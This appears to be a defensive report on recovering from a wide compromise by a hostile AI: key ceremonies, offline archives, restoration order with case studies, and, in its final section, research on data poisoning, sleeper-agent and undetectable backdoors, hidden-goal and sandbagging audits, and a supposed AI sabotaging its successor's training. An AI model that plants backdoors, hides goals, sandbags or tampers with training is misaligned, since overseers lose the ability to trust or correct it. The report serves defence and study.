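A rebuild starts with a new root key, made on a clean computer that has never been connected to a network. The key must be unpredictable, but statistical tests can't show that it is. Becker and colleagues designed a trojan for Intel's random-number generator that passed such tests.

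Dice are a good second source of randomness. Each roll of a fair die gives log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, so 100 rolls give about 258 bits, enough for a 256-bit key. Defenders can hash the rolls together with the output of a hardware generator. An attacker who can predict the generator's output still can't predict the hash without knowing the rolls.

A hostile program could ignore the dice rolls and choose a key that the attacker already knows. To detect this, defenders can enter the same rolls into an unrelated offline computer, using a method that always turns the same input into the same key, and compare the public keys, which should match. Both computers will have held the private key, so defenders must guard or destroy both machines.

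### Dividing control among five people

A person with sole control of the root key could lose it or surrender it under threat. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key among several people so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the computer encodes the key in a quadratic curve and gives each person one point on it, because it takes three points to determine a quadratic.

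Suppose the secret is 42 and all arithmetic is modulo 97, meaning that only the remainder after division by 97 counts. The computer picks two random numbers, here 5 and 3, and forms

f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x² (mod 97)

Each of the five people gets one value:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 50 | 64 | 84 | 13 | 45 |

Person 4's share, for example, is 42 + 20 + 48 = 110, which leaves 13. If persons 2, 3 and 4 meet, a standard formula called Lagrange interpolation tells them to multiply their shares by 6, −8 and 3:

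6 × 64 − 8 × 84 + 3 × 13 = −249

Adding 97 three times gives 42. Two people alone learn nothing about the secret, because for each of the 97 possible secrets, exactly one quadratic fits their two shares. Real schemes use a much larger prime than 97.

A key can be split among five people so that any three shares rebuild it. If each person independently has a 10% chance of giving up their share to an attacker, the attacker has about a 0.9% chance of getting at least three. The chance that three or more people lose their shares is the same if each independently has a 10% chance of losing one. The weak point is the computer that combines the shares, because it briefly holds the whole key.

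### Two working models

DNSSEC, the security extension for the system that turns internet domain names into addresses, has a single root key at the top. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, normally uses this key in public ceremonies four times a year. Each of the two guarded sites has seven outsiders assigned to it, and at least three must attend to release the smartcards that activate the key. Staff use a disc to boot a laptop that has no hard drive, and they read the disc's hash aloud so that others can compare it. ICANN streams each ceremony and publishes the script. Attendees still have to trust the maker of the hardware security module that holds the key.

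The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates, uses several separate keys so that nobody has to combine one. It divides the work among four roles:

- Root keys, which stay offline, sign the list of keys that may fill every role.
- Targets keys sign the hashes of the software files.
- A snapshot key signs the list of current file versions, so that an attacker can't combine old and new ones.
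- A timestamp key signs a short-lived statement of which list is the latest, so that an attacker can't hide a new update for long.

Each role can require several signatures. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, requires signatures from three of its five root keyholders. If an attacker steals two root keys, the other three holders can sign a new list of keys that replaces the stolen ones. Devices accept the new list only if enough keys from both the old list and the new one have signed it. An attacker with three root keys could install its own list, and the owners would then have to reach each device some other way.

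### Delivering the new root

Normally an old key signs its replacement, as in Microsoft's Secure Boot update. An attacker with the old key can also sign a replacement, which devices can't distinguish from the genuine one.

A waiting period before a new key is trusted can give people time to notice a false key, but it also delays a genuine one. For example, many of the servers that look up internet names can accept a new DNSSEC root key automatically if the old one has signed it, but only after seeing it consistently for 30 days. The first planned replacement of the root key took from October 2016 to October 2018, partly because ICANN postponed it when data suggested that many servers weren't ready.

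After a wide compromise, defenders should publish the fingerprint (hash) of the new root certificate through channels that the attacker can't alter unnoticed. They could print it in newspapers, post it in bank branches and send it by courier. The attacker may control the computers used to print newspapers, but the officials who made the key can check the printed copies. Defenders can send the certificate over the old network, because anyone with the fingerprint can check it.

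People must compare the whole fingerprint, which for a SHA-256 hash is 64 hexadecimal digits. If they check only the first eight, an attacker needs about 4.3 billion (2³²) attempts to make a key that matches, which is feasible on ordinary computers. They must also make the comparison on a clean device, because a compromised phone could display the expected digits.

### Re-enrolling people and revoking old keys

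Staff need new credentials, but they cannot use the old ones to prove who they are. A video call is poor evidence because AI can imitate a face and voice, and the staff database may contain invented employees. Defenders can instead enroll people in person, confirming each identity with paper records and colleagues who know the person, and having two officials approve each case. At ten minutes per person, 20 desks could enroll 10,000 people in about ten working days. Administrators enroll first because they have to set up the other accounts.

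The new root then signs new intermediate certificate authorities, which issue certificates for servers and programs. Defenders can usually wait to revoke an old key until its replacement works. If the attacker could use the old key to cause immediate harm, defenders should revoke it at once, even if that causes an outage.

Devices often keep accepting a certificate after it has been revoked. Many browsers accept a certificate if the service that reports revocations doesn't answer, so an attacker who controls the connection can block the response. Removing the old root certificate from each device is more reliable. Short lifetimes also help. Since March 2026, new public website certificates have been valid for at most 200 days, but root certificates often last for decades.

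As with Secure Boot, removing an old key can stop harmless software from running, so defenders should first use the hashes of known-good copies to approve the programs they still need.

### What Certificate Transparency can detect

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that Google engineers designed after the DigiNotar attack. The main browsers reject a public website certificate unless it carries signed promises that several logs will record it. Each log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so it can prove with about 30 hashes that a certificate is among a billion entries. If a log deleted an entry, the hash at the top of the tree would no longer match the value outsiders had saved.

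Today, an attacker with DigiNotar's access would have to record the rogue Google certificate in a public log, where Google could see it, or browsers would reject the certificate. During a clean-up, an organization can also use the logs to list every public certificate issued for its sites since the last clean date and revoke those it didn't request.

Checking the logs won't detect a stolen private key for a genuine certificate, because copying a key creates no new certificate. The logs also don't cover login tokens, so they would not have exposed Storm-0558. An AI that controlled a certificate authority and enough logs could issue a certificate carrying the logs' promises to publish it, and then not publish it. Independent monitors might discover this later by comparing the logs with certificates seen in use.

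### Whether AI has weakened the algorithms

All these measures depend on nobody being able to calculate a private key from the public one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that an AI model found on HAWK, a proposed signature method. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK was not in use, and its designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process, according to Keyfactor.

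In November, Anthropic published an attack that its AI had found on the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards for encryption and signatures that are meant to withstand quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer. The panel expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will threaten the standards.

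The more urgent concern is a set of discoveries that AI companies have disclosed only privately. On December 2, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* said that these discoveries affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's accompanying advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites and programs use for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than expected.

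That inference is uncertain. The NSA told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, but Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that the agency typically recommends only one algorithm of each type, so omission doesn't imply a flaw. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of these curves, was broken, though cryptographers call an algorithm broken even when an attack is impractical. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards and wants organizations to adopt them faster.

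Defenders who are replacing every key anyway have little reason to choose a 256-bit curve for a new root. They could use the strongest version of ML-DSA together with SLH-DSA, a NIST signature standard that relies only on hash functions, and have devices require both signatures. An attacker would then have to break two unrelated methods. This follows CIRG's advice to use the highest practical security level, combine different kinds of mathematics and make algorithms easy to replace. SLH-DSA signatures can be up to 50 KB, but a root key signs so rarely that their size hardly matters.

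Some older equipment can't use the new methods, especially where the manufacturer has fused a key into the chip. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't be upgraded yet.

If an attacker could break 256-bit elliptic curves in practice, keeping private keys in a vault would no longer protect them, and old signatures made with those curves would no longer be evidence that an archived file is genuine. A SHA-256 hash of the file, written on paper before the last clean date, would still be evidence.

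## Offline archives and the order in which to restore services

A hash written on paper can confirm that an old file is genuine, but only if someone kept the file. To rebuild after a wide compromise, defenders need source code, firmware images, installation discs and records that the attacker never reached, along with equipment that can read them. They will also have far fewer clean computers than they want, so they will have to decide which services to restore first.

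### What existing archives contain

The table describes three large archives, based on GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, Software Heritage (2026) and the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*.

| | Arctic Code Vault | Software Heritage | Sheltered Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | The latest version of active public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing source code | Source code from 421 million projects, including earlier versions | Customer account data from US financial institutions |
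| Size | 21 TB | About 2,000 TB | Varies by institution |
| Medium | 186 reels of film in an Arctic mine | Online servers, with mirrors in other countries | An encrypted vault, separate from the institution's other systems |
| Date | February 2, 2020 | Updated continuously | Updated every night |
| Access | Sealed for long-term storage | Open to the public, with some limits on bulk use | The institution and the platform it has chosen for restoring service |

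Only Sheltered Harbor was designed for recovery from a cyberattack. If a bank loses its systems and ordinary backups, another institution can use the vault to give customers access to their accounts, as ABA Banking Journal (2016) explained at the launch. By March 2019, members held 71% of US deposit accounts (ABA Banking Journal, 2019). FIS (2019), which runs systems for banks, described writing each day's data to tape and locking the tape in an offline vault.

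The organization behind Sheltered Harbor is closing. FS-ISAC's *Sheltered Harbor* announces that FS-ISAC, the organization's parent and a group through which financial companies share threat information, will make the specification available to all its members. It is unclear whether anyone will continue the independent audits.

GitHub's Arctic vault stores code on film in a mine, where an AI that acts only through networks can't alter it. The vault was built to last 1,000 years. Every reel has a guide that a person can read, and GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes a companion collection that explains how computers and software work. But GitHub saved only the newest version of each project, and it left out binaries over 100 KB from all but the most popular ones. Building a modern compiler from a tiny seed requires several old versions of GCC, which a snapshot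 of the newest version doesn't contain.

Software Heritage, a nonprofit, keeps old versions of software. It also encourages its mirrors to use different storage technologies so that one flaw won't destroy every copy, according to Software Heritage's *Roberto Di Cosmo on software sovereignty* (2026). This protects against deletion, but not against an implant that someone published as part of a normal project, because every mirror would copy it.

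An organization with enough money could keep its own offline copy of the Software Heritage archive. The archive's *Terms of use for bulk access* sets a few restrictions to protect its servers and the programmers whose work it stores. An LTO-9 tape holds 18 TB, so 2,000 TB would fit on 112 tapes. One drive would need about two months to read them all.

These archives lack some things that defenders would need, including most closed-source software, firmware images for particular motherboards, and the settings of individual power stations and hospital scanners. Each system's owner has to store these.

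### Choosing a date

Defenders would ideally restore from a copy made just before the last clean date. An archive made after the intruder arrived may contain an implant, while an older one contains security holes that developers have since fixed. For example, source code from February 2020 predates the XZ Utils backdoor by four years, but it contains a serious flaw in Log4j, a component that records events in Java programs. That flaw became public in late 2021 and let attackers take over servers around the world.

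Investigators will rarely know exactly when the AI arrived. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that it arrived within the past year, a 39% chance that it arrived in the four years before that, and a 1% chance that it came earlier. The chance that a copy was exposed to the AI is then 40% for a one-year-old copy and 1% for a five-year-old copy.

For software, the older copy is usually the better starting point, because its known vulnerabilities are publicly listed, unlike any implants in a newer copy. Defenders can keep the old system off the network while they review and install the fixes. They must finish this before connecting it, instead of updating afterwards as usual, because a capable AI could exploit an unfixed vulnerability within minutes of finding the system.

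Investigators may also have to move the estimated date of the compromise back, as they nearly had to at Hugging Face when earlier probing was discovered. Keeping one copy a month for a year, and one a year after that, would give defenders an earlier copy to restore from.

Old data may be useless. A bank, for example, can't resume business with five-year-old balances. Sheltered Harbor's nightly copies would provide recent balances if an attacker destroyed the bank's records, but if an AI had been changing balances for months, the copies would contain the false ones. The bank could look for tampering by comparing copies from different dates with each other and with the paper statements that some customers keep at home.

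### Keeping an archive trustworthy

CSBS, an association of US state bank regulators, advises banks to keep at least one backup offline or in an "immutable" format. Against a capable AI, the offline copy is safer, because immutable backups often depend on software to block changes, and an attacker who controls that software can remove the block. Write-once tape has a similar weakness because it relies on the drive's firmware to prevent overwriting. By contrast, developed film can't be recorded again, and a drive can damage a write-once optical disc but can't return burned spots to their unburned state.

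Hashes let defenders check a copy even if it came from an untrusted source. Printing one hash for each of Debian's 37,000 source packages would take about 620 pages at 60 hashes per page. A linked structure takes much less paper. Zacchiroli (2026) describes Software Heritage's archive as a Merkle graph, in which each item's hash depends on the hashes of the items it contains or refers to. A folder's hash covers its files, and a version's hash covers its folder and the version before it. Changing one character in an old file would change every hash that depends on it, so one printed hash is enough to check a project's recorded history up to the date of that hash.

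Software Heritage's identifiers use SHA-1, an older hash function. Researchers have made pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, though nobody is known to have matched the hash of an existing file chosen by someone else. Defenders should record SHA-256 hashes as well. They can publish the list on paper, like the fingerprint of a new root certificate, so that nobody can quietly replace it.

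An archive can outlast the equipment needed to read it. LTO-10 tape drives can't read LTO-9 tapes, so an organization has to store working drives with its tapes. It should also store computers with their batteries removed, and external hardware programmers for rewriting firmware. Flash drives are a poor choice for long-term storage because they can lose data after a few years without power. The organization should keep manuals, network diagrams and the archive's index on paper. If the archive is encrypted, it also has to preserve the key, for example by splitting it into shares held by several people.

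Restoration needs practice, but connecting an archive to a live computer exposes it to whatever is on that computer. Defenders can make several identical copies of the archive, open one for each rehearsal and never return it to storage. They can also test a random sample of discs. If 60 discs out of several thousand all read correctly, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% are bad, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05.

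Some rehearsals now assume that the equipment is suspect. FS-ISAC's *Steel Resolve Exercise* describes an international exercise, scheduled for July 28 and 29, 2026, that simulates a hidden supply-chain compromise of hardware across the financial sector. Participants would have to deal with conflicting data and limited recovery options.

### Which services come first

When the NSA could get only 50 of the 250 typewriters it wanted for Moscow, it gave them to the most sensitive offices. A society short of clean computers has a harder time choosing which services to restore first, because the services depend on one another. Officials in RAND's exercise didn't even have a good list of what to unplug first.

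NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Special Publication 800-184; Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) advises organizations to list their people, equipment and outside services before an attack and map what each depends on. Staff then restore infrastructure before applications, and each system only after those it depends on. A login server, for example, often has to come back before email and files. Minor functions can wait, even if they would be easy to restore.

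Some dependencies would not appear in any scan of the network. Bartock and colleagues give the example of a person who takes a result from one system and mails it to a colleague, who types it into another system.

The guide was written for one organization that can get help from others. In its example, the recovery team switches from email to meetings and telephone calls. After a wide compromise, the telephones might be suspect too.

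### A small dependency graph

The same method can be applied to a region. Suppose its main functions have these needs:

- Build systems, which produce clean software, run on their own generators and need nothing else.
- Power needs communications, because grid operators have to coordinate distant stations.
- Communications need power.
- Identity, meaning the servers that check who is logging in, needs build systems, power and communications.
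- Water needs power and communications.
- Hospitals need power, communications, identity and water.
- Payments need power, communications and identity.

To find an order, planners repeatedly pick a function whose dependencies are all met. They can start with build systems, but then no other function qualifies, because power depends on communications and communications depend on power. Planners have to replace one of these dependencies with manual work, which breaks the loop and makes an order possible. For example, engineers could work in the substations with battery-powered radios and paper switching plans until enough of the grid is running to power the telephone network.

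Grid operators already plan for a loop of this kind. Most large power stations need electricity to start, because it drives their pumps, fans and controls. If a whole grid fails, operators carry out a black start:

1. They start a station that needs little outside power, often a hydroelectric one with a small diesel generator or batteries to open its gates.
2. They use its output to energize a line to a larger station and start that station's equipment.
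3. They connect customers in small blocks, since supply and demand must stay balanced at every moment.
4. They build several separate islands of working grid this way, then join the islands once their voltages and frequencies match.

After Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, Spain used its hydroelectric stations and electricity from France and Morocco to restore its transmission grid, which took about 16 hours. If the neighboring grids had also been down, Spain would have had to rely on its own stations.

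Defenders could restore computing much as operators restore a power grid, by starting with a few clean machines, using them to clean more, and joining separate groups later. Grid operators can use instruments to check immediately whether two parts of the grid match, but defenders have no instrument that shows whether a group of computers is clean. Joining an infected group to a clean one might cause no visible problem for months.

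### How long each function would wait

Suppose workshops can deliver 1,000 clean machines a month. The third column below shows when each function would have all the machines it needs if functions are supplied in the order listed. In the last column, planners use 500 early machines to equip more workshops, which doubles output to 2,000 a month. All figures are invented.

| Function | Machines needed | Months, at 1,000 a month | Months, with more workshops first |
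|---|---|---|---|
| Build systems | 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Power | 800 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Communications | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Identity | 300 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Water | 500 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Hospitals | 3,000 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Payments | 1,200 | 7.0 | 4.1 |

Equipping the workshops delays power by about three days but restores payments almost three months sooner. The delay is worthwhile here because output doubles quickly. If the new workshops took three months to staff, power and water would have to come first.

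In the graph, neither hospitals nor payments need the other, so either could come first. Putting payments first would restore them at month 4.0 instead of 7.0, but would delay hospitals from month 5.8 to 7.0. Planners could also restore part of a function first. If 600 machines were enough for emergency departments and laboratories, those could be restored by month 3.4, followed by payments at 4.6 and the rest of the hospitals at 7.0.

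The table shows when a function could stop relying on suspect machines. Until then, the function has to run by hand or on suspect machines isolated from outside networks. People cannot live without water for almost three months, so a waterworks could, for instance, disconnect its control computers and have staff set the valves by hand and read mechanical gauges.

Operators can fall back on manual operation only if the manual equipment still exists. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, recommends that infrastructure operators keep manual or older ways of working in case their AI systems become untrustworthy. Jackson acknowledges that these methods are less efficient and cost money to maintain.

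### Maersk and the server that was switched off

The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild nearly all its Windows computers after destructive malware called NotPetya reached it on June 27, 2017, through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that the malware crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour. Adam Banks, the company's former security chief, recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) that shutting the network down took six to eight hours. Eight of the 3,492 computers in Copenhagen still worked.

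Maersk lost every online copy of Active Directory, the system that controls its Windows accounts. Backups of some other systems survived, but the index to them was on an infected server. The company recovered the directory from one server in West Africa that a power cut had taken offline before the attack. An employee flew to Europe with its hard drive.

Banks and his successor Andy Powell both place the server in Lagos, Nigeria, while Semperis' *U.S. Indictment of Sandworm Highlights the Importance of Protecting Active Directory* places it in Accra, Ghana. The journalist Andy Greenberg's account may explain the difference. He reports that the server was in Ghana and that an employee flew to Nigeria to hand the drive to a colleague who could travel to Britain.

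The directory still took nine days to restore, and Powell thought the target should be 24 hours. Banks estimated that the surviving copy saved up to four weeks.

Reports of how long Maersk's recovery took vary because they measure different things. Maersk's chairman said the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Deloitte, a consultancy that worked on the recovery, says the core systems, including more than 60,000 laptops, took five weeks. Banks said the business was fully back online after three months. The longest figure is the most useful for planning, because installing a computer doesn't restore the work that people did with it.

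CIO Dive (2018) reports that Maersk's shipping volume fell by only 20% while the company worked almost without computers. Staff communicated through WhatsApp groups and opened containers to find out what was in them, which was urgent for those carrying medicines.

Maersk rebuilt its computers instead of disinfecting them. Microsoft could break the malware's encryption, but only one computer at a time. The rebuild depended heavily on outsiders. Maersk bought laptops from ordinary shops and borrowed engineers from companies that had escaped the attack. When shops ran out of USB sticks, it sent the new installation files to its offices over networks belonging to Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte. Little of this help would be available after a global compromise.

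The African server was safe because NotPetya struck suddenly. The server had been off for only about two days, so an intruder who had arrived a month earlier could already have added a hidden administrator account to it. Bartock and colleagues warn that if the attacker still controls an account that manages the directory, restoring the directory also restores the attacker's access.

### Norsk Hydro and Jaguar Land Rover

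Ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company with about 35,000 employees, on March 19, 2019. The company refused to pay and restored its systems from backups while many plants switched to manual operation. Workers followed printed orders, and some who remembered the older methods taught the others.

Smelters kept running almost normally. A week after the attack, most of the division that shapes aluminum into parts was at 70% to 80% of its usual output, but its building-products unit had almost stopped production. The attack cost the company roughly $70 million. Manual operation can therefore keep some production going, but planners should test each process separately, because one that looks simple may depend on a computer for its measurements or orders.

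Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, had much more trouble. It shut down its systems after an attack at the end of August 2025, and its factories stopped for more than five weeks. Production began to restart on October 8 and returned to normal in mid-November. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy about £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations.

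By September 25, before restarting its assembly lines, the company had restored much of its invoicing, so that it could pay suppliers, along with the systems for distributing spare parts and selling finished vehicles. Many suppliers were small companies that were running out of cash, and the factories could not have restarted without them. In the regional example, this would be a reason to restore some payment systems before functions that seem more urgent.

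### Clean and suspect zones

Clean and suspect computers have to coexist during restoration. Defenders can put them in two zones with separate cables, accounts and administrators. A machine enters the clean zone only after staff have rebuilt and checked it. These checks can become a bottleneck. At Maersk, a team checked the security of more than 1,200 new servers in ten days. At that rate, the 7,000 machines in the regional example would take almost two months.

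People in the suspect zone still need files from the clean zone, such as software updates and lists of hashes. A one-way link, or data diode, can deliver these files. It has a light source at the clean end of an optical fiber and a sensor at the other, with nothing that can send light back. Because the receiver can't confirm that a file arrived, the sender transmits it several times and includes a hash.

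A data diode that sends data only from the clean zone to the suspect zone can't be used to attack the clean zone. Adding a second diode in the opposite direction would remove this protection, because data could then flow both ways. It is safer for people to carry data into the clean zone on write-once discs, in batches small enough to inspect.

The data itself may be dangerous, because an infected document from the old network could compromise a newly built computer. A document can contain a small program, called a macro, or be malformed in a way that exploits a flaw in the software that opens it. The attackers who returned to Barracuda's mail devices did this with spreadsheets.

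Defenders can remove most of this danger by converting files to a very simple format before moving them to the clean computer. A computer in the suspect zone opens the document and converts each page to a black-and-white image at 150 dots per inch. Each image has 1,240 × 1,754 dots, which takes 271,870 bytes at one bit per dot. The clean computer checks only that the file has the right length. Every sequence of that length is a valid picture, so an attacker cannot send a malformed file that passes the check. Qubes, an operating system designed for security, converts suspect PDFs in a similar way.

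The drawback is that people can no longer search or edit the text without retyping it or running character-recognition software. For bank records, defenders could instead accept only lines of a fixed length, with digits and letters in set positions. A standard format like Sheltered Harbor's helps because many banks can use the same small checking program.

Neither method shows whether the contents are true, since a forged invoice can be converted to a picture and a false balance can have the right number of digits. Archived text can also contain instructions meant for an AI model, so defenders who use AI to sort their archives should not let that model send commands or change files.

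Eventually, organizations have to reconnect with one another. The *Reconnection Framework* (2025) from SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, divides this into five steps: assess, remediate, assure, reconnect and recover. In the assurance step, the attacked firm convinces its partners, possibly dozens of them, that the problem is fixed and won't recur.

After a wide compromise, both sides would need this assurance, and neither could treat the other's scans as strong evidence. They could exchange hashes of everything they had installed, let each other's engineers inspect a random sample of machines, and begin with a link that carries only fixed-format payment records.

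## Whether AI models and training data can be trusted again

Organizations that have restored their computers will also want to use their AI models again, including the ones that search source code for implants. A model is harder to clear of suspicion than an ordinary program because its behavior comes from training rather than written instructions.

### What a hash can show about a model

Nobody can read a language model's weights and list what the model will do, whereas a reviewer can find the line of code that makes a login program accept a second password. The weights are billions of numbers, which a computer multiplies and adds in a long series of steps to produce each word of an answer. Training adjusts them slightly, many thousands of times, until the model predicts its training text well. A behavior can depend on weights throughout the file, and those weights can also affect many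 other behaviors.

This makes it a good place for a model backdoor, which is behavior that an AI model has been trained to show only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger could be a phrase, a writing style or a sign that some code belongs to a government contractor.

Defenders who want to use a model again have three separate questions to answer:

- Has anyone altered the file since training ended?
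- Did anyone tamper with the training data?
- Was the model hostile when training ended, whatever the cause?

Hashes and signatures can show only whether someone altered a file. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that an attacker could train a poisoned copy of a model and replace the genuine one with it. They recommend signing each checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, and regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with a recorded one. Hugging Face's statement that it found no tampering with its public models is also about altered files. A model that learned a backdoor in training would pass a hash check, because its hash has never changed.

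A hash can show that a dataset is the one a company archived in 2024, but not whether someone had already planted text on the web pages it came from. A model might also be hostile without any attacker, if training gave it goals that its developers didn't intend. Banerjee and Aarne think a capable model of this kind might tamper with its successor's training.

### How little poisoned data is enough

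Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

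With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models didn't protect the largest ones. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and subtler behaviors may need more examples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. This behavior took longer to train than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which needed fewer than 1,000 examples.

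Filtering the training data gives limited protection. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that 250,000 documents would be about 0.0003% of the text used to train a model with 5 trillion parameters. Their estimate assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested.

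Some poisoned training data is also very hard to recognize. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

Training data can pass a trait from one AI model to another even when the data is just lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too, giving answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

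The effect, called subliminal learning, requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model, the general model that developers adapt for particular uses. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Whichever explanation is right, defenders should avoid training a new model on text from a suspect model that shares its base. This requires records of which model wrote each piece of synthetic text.

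### Backdoors that survive repair

Further training on good behavior may not repair a compromised model. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues tried it on "sleeper agents", models they had deliberately given backdoors. The backdoors survived safety training, and training the models against bad behavior could hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

A later paper, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), reports that targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues found that it did so slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

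### Backdoors that no test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into those a bank should approve and those it should refuse.

One way to plant a backdoor in any classifier is to add a signature checker. In a classifier that screens loan applications, the checker treats part of each application as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. The attacker has the private key and can make a valid signature by changing small details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. Someone without the key cannot find any application on which the altered classifier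 and the original disagree. But an expert who examined the weights might notice the checker.

Their other method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple network that computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

Here x is the input. The program draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attack works like this:

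1. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector k to the input changes every gᵢ·x by almost exactly a whole number plus one half.
2. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding k reverses the sign of every term in the sum.
3. The sum therefore changes sign, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

The attacker uses the normal training program and data and tampers only with the random numbers. To distinguish the tampered numbers from properly generated ones, a detector would have to solve a lattice problem, the kind of mathematics behind the new encryption standards. Proof that a company followed its training procedure is therefore not enough unless someone also guarantees that the random numbers were generated properly.

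The proof for this method covers networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive the long training that follows a large network's random initialization, so the result doesn't show that today's language models can contain one.

Poisoning is also limited in what it can hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognize the trigger, defenders can learn to recognize it too by repeating the training with as many labeled examples as the attacker used. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defenders' reconstruction both worked when the secret behind the trigger was simple, and both failed when it was cryptographically hard.

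This helps only defenders who have already collected examples of the trigger. It also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers.

### What detectors and auditors have found

Detectors work best on backdoors like the ones their designers had in mind. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple tests of a model's internal values recognized when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, ranking a bad case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. A backdoor trained to evade these tests might not show the same signs.

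Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research toward a backdoor scanner that doesn't need the trigger in advance. The scanner gets a model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorized, then looks for recurring phrases. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It works mainly on fixed triggers and offers no guarantee.

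Another method finds phrases close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a sleeper agent that responds to a deployment marker. The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them as leads.

Auditors face a harder job when they don't know what kind of behavior to look for. Researchers have tested this in several ways:

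- Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes a game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden goal. Their techniques included analysis of its training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how AI agents did in the same game.
- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave 56 models one hidden behavior each, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses.
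- Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned, and tested it on the same 56 models.
- *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had auditors look for models that deliberately did badly on tests. The auditors didn't know how anyone had trained the models and could not compare them with the originals.

| Test | What the auditors knew or had | Result |
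|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, human teams | Several techniques, including data analysis | Three of four teams found it |
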